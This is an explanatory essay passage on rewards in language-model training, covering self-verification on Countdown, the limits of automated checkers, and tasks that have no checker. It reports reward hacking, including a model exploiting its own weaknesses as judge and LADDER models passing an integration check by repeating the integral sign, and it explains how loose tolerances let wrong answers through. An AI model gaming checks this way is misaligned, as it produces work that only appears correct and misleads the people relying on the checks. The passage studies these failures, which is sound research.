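In the self-verification runs, the model itself must have supplied the reward, with a scoring program used for comparison. The paper is slightly ambiguous about this because it says that the program determined whether expressions were correct. But the appendix prints the instructions given to the model as judge, and the results track how often the model's verdicts matched the program's, which was not always.

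Both models reached higher accuracy with self-verification than with the entropy reward. Reward accuracy fell around step 200, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own weaknesses as a judge. Reward accuracy then recovered and settled above 50%, while the number of truly correct expressions kept rising.

He and colleagues present this as an example of an external reward, but it is intrinsic by the definition used here because the model produces every verdict. The instructions provide outside help by listing the rules to check, such as using each number exactly once. This replaces a general question about correctness with a few easy ones.

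The results depended on how well the model could follow those instructions. The 1.7B base model improved with only one of two prompts, while the instruction-tuned version improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. Countdown is also unusually favourable because its solutions are simple to check completely. Checking a solution to a competition problem may require most of the reasoning that the model got wrong the first time.

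### What a checker leaves out

A checker tests only the conditions written into it. In early versions of *LADDER*, models passed the numerical test without integrating anything. The paper reports that some answers just repeated the integral sign. These presumably passed because the software evaluated the unsolved integral numerically and got a matching result. Simonds and Yoshiyama added filters to reject such answers.

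This flaw was easy to notice because the answers looked absurd, but others are harder to see. With a tolerance of 1%, an answer that uses 3.15 in place of π can pass, and a check that uses five intervals may miss an error that affects only a small part of the range.

A fixed checker does not get worse as the model improves, as He and colleagues note. But training rewards whatever the checker accepts, so responses that exploit a flaw in the checker can become common even if they were rare at first. Checking a sample of accepted answers by another method can reveal this. Simonds and Yoshiyama did so by comparing their final results with the official solutions.

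Many tasks have no such checker. Yang and colleagues give the examples of creative writing, open-ended questions and complex tasks for AI agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable and their quality can depend on context, preferences or long-term consequences. A language model can score the outcomes, but its score is another proxy for quality.

Even among the engineer's forty problems, some answers would be harder for a program to check than others. If the problem is to find a number that satisfies an equation, a program can substitute the answer and check that the equation holds. If the problem is to find the smallest such number, the program also has to rule out everything smaller. If the problem is to count the possible arrangements, the program may have to count them all itself, which means solving the original problem.
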